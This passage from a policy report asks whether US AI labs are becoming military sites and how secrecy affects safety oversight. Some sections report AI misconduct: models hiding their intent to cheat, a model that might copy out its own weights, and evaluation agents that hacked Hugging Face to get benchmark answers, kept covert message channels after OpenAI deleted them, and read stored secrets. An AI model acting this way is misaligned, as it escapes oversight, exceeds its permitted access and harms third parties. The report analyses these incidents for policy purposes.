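| People | The lab bars foreign staff | No foreigner may work on the main model for six months or more | Export orders, lawsuits, staff accounts | No, apart from a brief bar at Anthropic in June |
| Premises | Facility clearance | It covers the legal entity that trains the main model | Court records | Anthropic received one; its reach is unclear |
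| Premises | Accredited secret rooms | The main research happens inside them | Job advertisements, building permits | OpenAI is hiring people to run some; no sign that its main research has moved |
| Premises | Soldiers or federal officers guard the site | They control who enters | Observation, local press | None known |
| Information | Research is classified | The main model's methods or weights are secret by law | Almost none | None announced; cannot be known |
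| Information | Officials review publications | Even uncleared staff must submit papers | Staff accounts, lawsuits | None known |
| Resources | Revenue from defence and intelligence | Half of all revenue | Filings of listed companies | Far below, on known contracts |
| Resources | Computing for defence | Half of training capacity | Contracts | Cannot be known; no sign of it |

Secrecy can hide some of these signs completely. If officials classified half of a lab's research, the staff could not lawfully describe it, and the public record might look much as it does now. Other signs, such as a general bar on foreign staff, are easier to check. OpenAI had no such bar in September 2026, since Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, was working there.

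Government money will also become easier to trace as labs sell shares to the public. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least a tenth of its revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. Even at its full value, the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth less than half a per cent of what the company has reportedly committed to spend on computing each year. This compares a contract with spending rather than revenue, but the gap is very wide. The disclosures could still leave out some government money, because a lab may sell through a cloud company or a contractor such as Palantir and not record the income as coming from the government.

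### Facility clearance and foreign owners

Despite its name, a facility clearance belongs to a company. DCSA, the agency that handles most of these clearances, defines one in *Mitigation Process* as an "administrative determination" that a company is eligible for access to classified information. The rules are in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A company cannot apply for itself, so a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, on the grounds that the company needs classified information for a contract or a bid. The company must also be organised under US law, and its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold personal clearances.

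A lab with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material. It might therefore have a clearance but nowhere to keep classified documents, and send its engineers to read them in a government building. Officials also assess a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so a lab could put its classified work in a subsidiary and keep most of its researchers out of that work. If officials revoke the clearance, the company must return or dispose of the classified material it holds, but it can keep selling its commercial models.

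The rules forbid companies from using a security clearance in their advertising. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance became public largely because a court described it. However, companies may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, and OpenAI's job advertisements are the best public evidence of its preparations for classified work. In 2025 OpenAI sought a candidate who had built and accredited several rooms for classified work "from the ground up", according to Glynn Capital's repost of the advertisement, *Head of Industrial Security*. OpenAI's *Industrial Security Lead* (2026), posted in February, described a job "building and managing secure facilities" for work with government partners. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO Government Programs Lead* (2026) placed some of that work in San Francisco.

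Other advertisements suggest that OpenAI expects this work to grow. It is seeking a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* to help "support classified work at scale" with the intelligence agencies. A *Personnel Security Specialist* would process clearances and handle a "high-volume case queue", which implies more than a handful of cleared staff, though OpenAI gives no number. For its *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* job, OpenAI asks for experience with special access programmes, whose secrets are more tightly restricted than ordinary classified material. These advertisements show what OpenAI plans, and the plans may be delayed or fail.

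Foreign investors can prevent a company from getting a clearance. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is ineligible while a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. It does not matter whether the investor has used that power. Officials consider whether a foreign government owns the stake, how sensitive the secrets are and whether the company has broken technology-transfer rules. The usual remedy depends on the investor's position:

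- If the investor cannot claim a board seat, the board can pass a resolution excluding it from secrets and from influence over classified work.
- If the investor has a right to board representation but not control, at least one cleared US citizen must join the board as an outside director.
- If the investor controls the company, it may keep a minority voice on the board under a special security agreement. Officials must then decide separately whether access to the most sensitive categories of secrets serves the national interest.
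- Alternatively, a controlling investor can hand its votes to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved, through a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

A large foreign investment can put government-approved directors on a company's board. Officials assessing xAI, for example, would want to know what rights the Saudi company Humain received for its investment. The approved directors are there to protect secrets, not to choose what a lab trains. But proxy holders also vote on the company's business, so their appointment would be a sign worth recording.

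Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, suggests that founders who may want a clearance consider limiting foreign investment from the beginning. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that officials may soon extend reviews of foreign investment to all companies with defence contracts, which could include labs that sell the Pentagon only unclassified services.

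### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of war has its own test for when an enemy may attack a building, which does not depend on who runs the company. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions. The building must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A building that fails either condition is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but the same definition applies to them as customary law.

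Whether a data centre counts as a military site depends mainly on how armed forces use it now or will use it, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A contract between the owner and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to serve military operations. A centre that stores intelligence or runs a targeting system would clearly contribute to military action, while one that held only the personnel files of civilian park rangers would not. An enemy could not lawfully bomb a lab's data centre just because the lab had trained a military model there a year earlier, but the attack might be lawful if the lab was still updating the model there.

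An attacker must have enough information to expect a concrete military advantage, and if in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Even if the building qualifies as a military target, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Backups elsewhere reduce that gain, since the enemy can recover its data. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm when a building has both military and civilian customers. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military and do not count the loss of civilian servers inside it, so a bank's servers could lose their protection because an army rents machines in the same building. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count that loss.

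These rules began to matter in practice on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iran hit the Bahrain site again in April and July. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, one of them Iranian, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026). In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three Emirati zones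 (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

Iran's explanations mostly fail the legal test. State television said that the March strikes were meant to identify how the centres supported enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that before it attacks. At the end of March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, including Nvidia, Google and Tesla, as "legitimate targets" for helping to design and track targets in Iran (News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google*). The law doesn't allow an attacker to target everything a company owns. According to Goldman, Iran said after the July strike that Amazon provided cloud services to US military intelligence. Amazon has large Pentagon contracts, but they don't show what was on the servers in Bahrain.

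Neither Just Security nor UNIDIR found public information showing that any of the data centres hit in March served military operations. US rules generally keep the military's contracted data inside the United States or on its bases. SMEX, a digital-rights group, wants no data centre to count as a lawful target, but it also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming targets. Under the existing definition of a lawful target, it would be hard to argue that a centre running a targeting system is civilian.

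In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi by name, saying they would strike it if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The threat was therefore retaliatory and did not depend on any military use of the campus. The Emirates have since considered building underground and deploying drone and missile interceptors (BOL News, *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*). By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*).

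An attack is poor evidence that a lab has become military, because an enemy may strike a company that has no military role in the region. A lab can also make all its own decisions and still run its models in a building that is a lawful target. UNIDIR asks whether governments and companies should physically separate military from civilian computing. Separation would protect civilian customers and make it easier to see how much of a lab's computing serves defence.

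A company's engineers are civilians, so an enemy may not attack them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR expects that suppliers may have to send more technicians close to the fighting. OpenAI's contract already allows the military to send OpenAI engineers to combatant commands, though this would not affect most of the company's staff.

### Three sites compared

The comparison below applies the signs to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, to an imaginary supplier of missile parts that sells mostly to the Pentagon, and to OpenAI.

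| Sign | Los Alamos, 1943 | Missile-parts supplier | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release needs approval | Yes | Exports only | No standing rule |
| Officials can order the main work | Yes | No, it can decline to bid | None known |
| Half of core staff cleared | Yes | Usually | Unknown |
| Foreigners barred | No | Usually | No |
| Facility clearance | Not needed: an Army site | Yes | Probably |
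| Main work in secret rooms | Yes | Often | No sign of it |
| Military guards | Yes | No | None known |
| Main work classified | Yes | Often | None announced |
| Officials review publications | Yes | For contract work | None known |
| Half of revenue from defence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Half of computing for defence | Yes | Usually | Unknown |

Los Alamos was a military site even though the University of California operated it under contract and most of its scientists were civilians, who had resisted a plan to make them Army officers. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, controlled its purpose and priorities, while soldiers guarded the gates and censors read the mail. The laboratory still admitted British scientists, who began to arrive in December 1943. A lab that employs foreigners may therefore be under military control, particularly if they come from allied countries.

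Counting the signs that a site is military would give the wrong answer for the missile-parts supplier, which shares most of them with Los Alamos. The government can make the supplier fill priority orders for parts it already produces, but its managers can decline to bid for the next missile, sell the defence business or start making medical equipment. The armed forces are its main customer and have great influence over it, but they do not run it.

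OpenAI's known defence income was only a few million dollars at most by March 2026. Its cleared staff and secure rooms probably serve a government team separate from its main research. It is harder to tell who decides on releases, because Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. If no lab dared to release a model over officials' objections, this voluntary consultation would amount to an approval requirement, even without a law.

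### False alarms and staged signs

Guards and fences are the features most often mistaken for signs that a lab has become a military site. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* works in the company's own security department, and any company with buildings full of expensive chips would want someone in that job. A lab that adopted the strictest of RAND's security levels would look even more like a military base without becoming one. Missile interceptors around a data centre in Abu Dhabi would show that the Emirates considered the site valuable and vulnerable, but not that the armed forces controlled the models inside.

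Heavy military use of a lab's models is also an unreliable sign that the lab has become a military site. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model at the time of their dispute, yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The White House responded to the lawsuit by saying that no company would dictate how the military operates, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. That claim is about the use of AI in war and doesn't settle who decides what Anthropic trains next.

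A company can also manipulate some of these signs. To attract defence contracts, it might put a retired general on its board, advertise for staff with security clearances and open a room for classified work that few people use. To look more independent than it is, it could move classified work to a differently named subsidiary and publicise its open research. Governments can also mislead, by calling a requirement voluntary when a lab that refused would lose its contracts.

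Public disagreements are harder to fake because they are expensive. Anthropic lost government business and spent months in court after refusing the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not control the company in February 2026. OpenAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is much weaker evidence either way, because both a company under military control and an independent one that wanted the contract would have accepted them.

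### Why decisions should weigh most

The US government already uses a test of this kind in its rules for reviewing foreign investments. In those rules, eCFR's *Control* defines control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". That power may come from shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. The same test can apply to the government's own power over a lab.

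If any government power over a company counted as state control, every American company would be state-controlled, because the President can invoke emergency laws against any of them. A lab should therefore count only if the government's power over it is specific and quick to use, and the lab can't realistically refuse. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was specific and quick, but Commerce is a civilian department. A power to block sales also leaves the company free to choose what it develops, as drug regulation does for medicine companies.

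A sensible rule would therefore call a lab a de facto military site only if national-security officials could order or forbid its main training runs and it had crossed at least one threshold in each of the people, premises and information categories. Revenue and computing would be supporting evidence. Los Alamos meets this rule, but the missile-parts supplier does not. On public evidence, no frontier lab met it in late 2026, though that conclusion could be wrong if a lab had received a classified order.

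Under the rule, a lab could also count as a military site while still looking civilian in most respects. It would count if officials used the Defense Production Act to make it retrain its main model and cleared staff did the classified work in secret rooms, even if it kept its private investors and earned nearly all its money from the public.

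## What secrecy and military direction do to AI safety work

A lab loses control of an AI system when the system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. To prevent this, researchers have to notice bad behaviour early, understand its cause and persuade whoever is in charge to wait until it is fixed. Secrecy limits who can study the system, while military direction changes who decides whether to wait. Either can exist without the other. For example, a private company can keep its research secret without military direction, and so can a civilian agency that runs a weapons programme.

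### How state control could lower the risk

Better security keeps a model away from thieves, who have no reason to follow the lab's safety policy and might connect the model to systems the lab had kept closed to it. The same barriers can also contain the model itself. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a powerful enough model could escape by copying its own weights to outside computers, even before its training is complete. The slow outgoing connection in the SL5 Standard would obstruct the model as well as a spy, but it would not stop a model from deceiving staff or sabotaging research inside the building.

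Security could also make it safer for the leading lab to slow down. Suppose a lab is a year ahead of its nearest foreign rival and finds that its new model deceives its testers. It could spend six months on the problem and still be ahead, unless the rival had stolen the model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a lead is unlikely to last long enough for this, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Rivals also catch up through their own research, published methods and distillation, so guarding the weights would protect only part of a lead.

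The paper also rejects the argument that democracies must build AGI first to give it good values, because other states could acquire the winner's system and modify it. This is a strong objection to racing with poor security, but it is also a reason to guard the weights. A more serious objection is that a government that had worked hard for a lead might not use it to proceed cautiously.

Officials and labs take more risks when they think a rival is close behind, and intelligence agencies can help them find out whether it is. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She thinks Western observers have overestimated China in a similar way. DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in January 2025, although later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing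 trends. She would separate the analysts who track foreign progress from the people building the model, because the builders might welcome exaggerated reports as a reason to go faster.

A government can also make every lab slow down at once. A company that pauses alone falls behind, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single state project could set one list of conditions for stopping training. But this power is of little use if the government mainly wants to win the AI race. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes President Trump warning against restrictions that would mean "all of a sudden we come in second to China".

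### How it could raise the risk

The clearest evidence of harm so far concerns CAISI. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models for the government. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

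By November the body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent leader and was still not publishing. The Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people told the AP that working closer to the President could bring the body more prominence and money. That might improve its tests, but it would not let anyone outside government check them.

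The testing framework required by the June order is secret too. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports critics' objection that governments do not approve medicines or cars by secret methods. It responds that officials cannot yet certify any model as safe, and that the process mainly gives them a head start on new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of keeping cyberattack methods secret, but it doesn't justify hiding evidence that a model deceives its developers.

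Outside criticism matters because nobody yet knows how to test AI agents well. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If a government test had this flaw, outside researchers could point it out only if they knew how the test worked.

RUSI's three concerns about access, which are fragmentation, exclusion and capture, also apply to safety research:

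- Labs and governments have no shared idea of how much access an independent evaluator needs. RUSI expects evaluators to need more of it as models improve, so a patchwork of private arrangements could leave them unable to give real assurance.
- Researchers outside the favoured group cannot repeat important tests. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.
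- RUSI sees some independent evaluators moving closer to the security agencies, which could make them less willing to criticise a government project.

RUSI also fears that officials will concentrate on the most advanced closed models and neglect ordinary protections such as secure logins.

Secrecy can also keep useful findings from other labs. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it often continued to cheat but hid its intentions. Publishing the result allowed other developers to avoid the same mistake. A secret programme would have a reason to classify such a result, because it reveals something about how the programme trains its models. Citizenship rules would also exclude many of the people best able to find such faults.

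The last danger is that people who believe their mission is urgent will override doubts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Harvard study that found American nuclear leaders went ahead with tests without properly evaluating the risks, because they feared a failure of deterrence more. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, designers expected about six megatons and got fifteen, partly because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Because of secrecy, outside physicists had no chance to catch the mistake, though they might have made it too.

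Military organisations can encourage junior staff to speak up. On American aircraft carriers, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt flight operations. The emergency pause that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would work similarly. A spy could abuse it to delay the work, so she would require senior approval for a pause longer than an hour. A commander who wanted the model quickly would still have to tolerate false alarms.

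### Whistleblowing under secrecy law

An engineer at a civilian lab who thinks a model is dangerous can tell a regulator or, at greater legal risk, a journalist. The company may sue over a broken contract or disclosed trade secrets, but federal law protects people who disclose them in confidence to officials or lawyers in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Since January 2026 California has also protected certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, though state law cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

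If the government has classified a safety finding, telling a journalist about it may be a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 provides for up to ten years in prison for giving national-defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue for one. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a former NSA contractor, to more than five years for sending a news outlet one classified report on Russian interference in American elections. An engineer with evidence that a secret military model was hiding its aims could face the same charge.

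The lawful channels for reporting concerns about secret work lead to other people with clearances. Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence missed the seven-day deadline by weeks. Congress received the complaint only after the inspector general had told lawmakers it existed.

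Many lab employees on a government project would be contractors. A 2013 law, made permanent in 2016, protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it largely excludes work for the intelligence agencies, which has separate rules. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this wording suits AI, because an engineer may have good reason to suspect that a model is dangerous without being able to say what it will do or when. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She notes that nobody has tested whether existing protections cover complaints made through an agency's internal dissent channel.

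An agency can also punish an employee who complains by withdrawing their clearance, which would end their work on the project. The law forbids this kind of reprisal, but the employee must usually seek a remedy within the executive branch, because courts rarely review clearance decisions.

### Whether visible militarization speeds up a race

Using soldiers to guard AI labs could change what other governments do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and want the United States to avoid provoking China (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Barnett and Scher expect an American national project to alarm other countries, and think China might respond by racing or by threatening sabotage. Either response would leave American developers with less time for caution. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*,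 even a false belief that a rival is months from AGI could cause a crisis.

Military guards and a presidential order to build superintelligence would be much better evidence that a lab is building a decisive weapon than a $200 million Pentagon contract is. There is some evidence for the objection that rivals already regard the labs as weapons programmes, so visible militarization would change little. The Pentagon announces its AI contracts, President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Iran has named American technology companies as targets. But a government can believe that a lab sells software to the Pentagon without believing that officials have ordered it to build a decisive weapon. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, its leaders have either not concluded that such an order exists or not acted on that conclusion.

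Hiding the militarization might not help. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably developing a bomb. If leading AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to closed sites, foreign analysts would probably notice too. They would also find it hard to judge how far the work had gone because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

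Strong security at a lab would stop foreign governments from stealing its technology, but it would also stop their spies from learning roughly how far behind they are. That uncertainty might frighten those governments into speeding up, even though the same security would let the lab's own country slow down safely.

As a partial remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project at a US national laboratory to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI training. Its staff would need less demanding clearances than the people building the models and could work with foreign experts. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested methods for checking compliance with a limit on underground nuclear tests.

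### Which harms come from secrecy and which from the military

After 1946 civilians ran American nuclear research, but much of it stayed secret. If AI research were run the same way, generals would not decide what to train, but secrecy would still prevent outsiders from checking results, keep findings from circulating, and leave whistleblowers at risk of prison. A private company can block outside checks and withhold findings on its own, and the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing were civilians.

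Military authority adds operational pressure, because a commander may need a model in a battle and people under military orders have less freedom to refuse. The control clause in the White House memorandum could also delay the replacement of a faulty model, even an unclassified one.

Limited secrecy and civilian control can also provide these benefits. To prevent theft, a lab has to keep its weights and the details of its defences secret, but it can often describe how a model misbehaves without revealing either. A coordinated slowdown requires legal authority over the labs, which Congress could give to a civilian regulator. The safest arrangement would therefore be for labs to guard their weights closely and publish as many safety findings as possible, and for civilians to decide whether to stop a training run.

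### Safeguards inside classified work

| Safeguard | What it could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared independent evaluators | Test models and examine secret results | Officials can refuse or withdraw their clearances |
| Dissent channel | Give an engineer's objection a technical review | The programme may ignore the outcome |
| Inspector general | Obtain records, hear complaints and report to Congress | Few AI specialists; the President can dismiss the person |
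| Congressional committees | Hold closed hearings and withhold money | They depend heavily on what officials tell them |
| Replication by outside researchers | Almost nothing until officials release the findings | Secrecy removes it |

Evaluators with security clearances are the nearest substitute for outside researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling their oversight on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that monitors the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. By law, its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. The department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI board whose decisions are binding, with more than a simple majority of its members required for each major step.

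For dissent, she prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three reviews a technical objection. Ideally, its members come from outside the objector's chain of command. In her version, a representative could present the case so the engineer stayed anonymous, and the engineer could appeal. This would work under full classification, because everyone involved could hold a clearance.

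Inspectors general have broader powers, but they are less independent than they appear. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and a version of each report without sensitive material must be made public within 60 days. But the Defense Secretary can block an investigation on national-security grounds, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that these offices have the technical knowledge to judge AI risks, and suggests a special inspector general for the project.

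Congress has the strongest powers, because it can change the law or withhold funding. But for some of its most secret programmes, the Pentagon may inform only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees, who cannot freely seek advice from outside experts. Even CAISI, a civilian body, had not resumed publishing reports by November 2026, though lawmakers had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

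## Whether dangerous capability still appears first in civilian hands

Safeguards inside secret programmes matter most if dangerous AI systems first appear there. The civilian-first premise holds that they will appear in civilian organisations instead. People who rely on the premise may have any of five claims in mind:

- A civilian organisation trains the system.
- It owns the system.
- It decides when to release the system and to whom.
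- Civilians are the first to use the system.
- Civilians are the first to learn that the system is dangerous.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a company could train and own a model that an intelligence agency uses first. Arguments about AI safety depend most on the claims about release and knowledge, because someone has to know about a danger and be able to hold the model back. Three events in 2026 provide evidence about the claims, but all of them concern cyberattacks, so they are weaker evidence about other capabilities.

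### Mythos Preview and the NSA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its staff had tested the model for about a month. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's own tests, reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write code to exploit them. In one test, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way of taking over a computer remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

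Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. The skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which commercial customers also want. A company trying to build a better programming assistant can therefore end up with a powerful cyberweapon before any defence agency asks for one.

Anthropic had an interest in making the model sound formidable. Woodward and Rogoyski say labs use warnings about dangerous models as publicity while raising enormous sums. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic could publish details of only a few. But some outside evidence supports its claims. Contractors whom Anthropic hired to check 198 of the model's reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants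 a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

Anthropic chose who got the model. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials, so some people in government learned of the danger after Anthropic did but before the public.

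On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to use Mythos in federal agencies, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using the model. One said the NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the Axios report.

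By June the NSA's interest in Mythos had reportedly moved beyond defence. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the agency first used the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and was now exploring offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises the same report more strongly, saying the NSA was already using the model offensively. It adds that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. Nobody has publicly confirmed a live operation.

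The NSA's eagerness suggests that it had nothing as good. If it had secretly built an equal model, it would have had less reason to take one from a company its own department had blacklisted. This is weak evidence, because the agency might also have wanted to see what the model could do in other people's hands, but it is better evidence than the absence of a known government model.

There is less support for the claim that civilians use such systems first. Anthropic's staff and partners were the first to run Mythos Preview, but they used it to test and repair software. A state may have been the first to use it against an adversary. A Chinese state-sponsored operation in 2025 was the first publicly reported cyberattack that AI carried out largely by itself. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers used Anthropic's commercial coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical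 work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks to measure their full ability. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main attacker was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

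*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct the events. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports the alarm on 27 June.

- **8 May:** An agent with an impossible task attacks Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI. The attack fails, but the agent finds that it can leave files there. Other agents soon use the store as a message board.
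- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet indirectly through Artifactory.
- **26 June:** Agents exploit an unknown flaw to run commands on Artifactory. A monitoring tool raises an alarm the next day, but on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation.
- **4 July:** The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI deletes their messages and fixes the flaw. Four days later they find another way to communicate.
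- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents have attacked it. OpenAI asks whether the attack has affected OpenAI.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents carried out the attack.

METR later found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

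A private company trained and owned these models, and civilians noticed the danger first. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks without grasping how serious they were, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A civilian lab may therefore have the first evidence of a danger and still be slow to understand it.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had gone rogue. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex ways through a computer system, and that people had failed to isolate them. But OpenAI itself called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In some training runs, agents had received rewards after breaking into parts of their environment, which may have taught them to do it again.

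The government's 30-day preview would have been a poor way to catch this, because nobody planned to release the prototype. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

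On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Here too, the company reached its finding before the promised official tests.

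OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it.

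OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's explanation refers to the company's own framework and doesn't mention government approval. Officials may have given advice in private, but OpenAI evidently wanted the public to see the plan as the company's decision.

The company also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. This helps explain why a lab is usually the first to know about a danger. It also means that when the public learns of a danger depends partly on when the company chooses to test for it and announce it.

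### Capabilities and government measures in order

| Date in 2026 | Capability or incident | Government measure |
|---|---|---|
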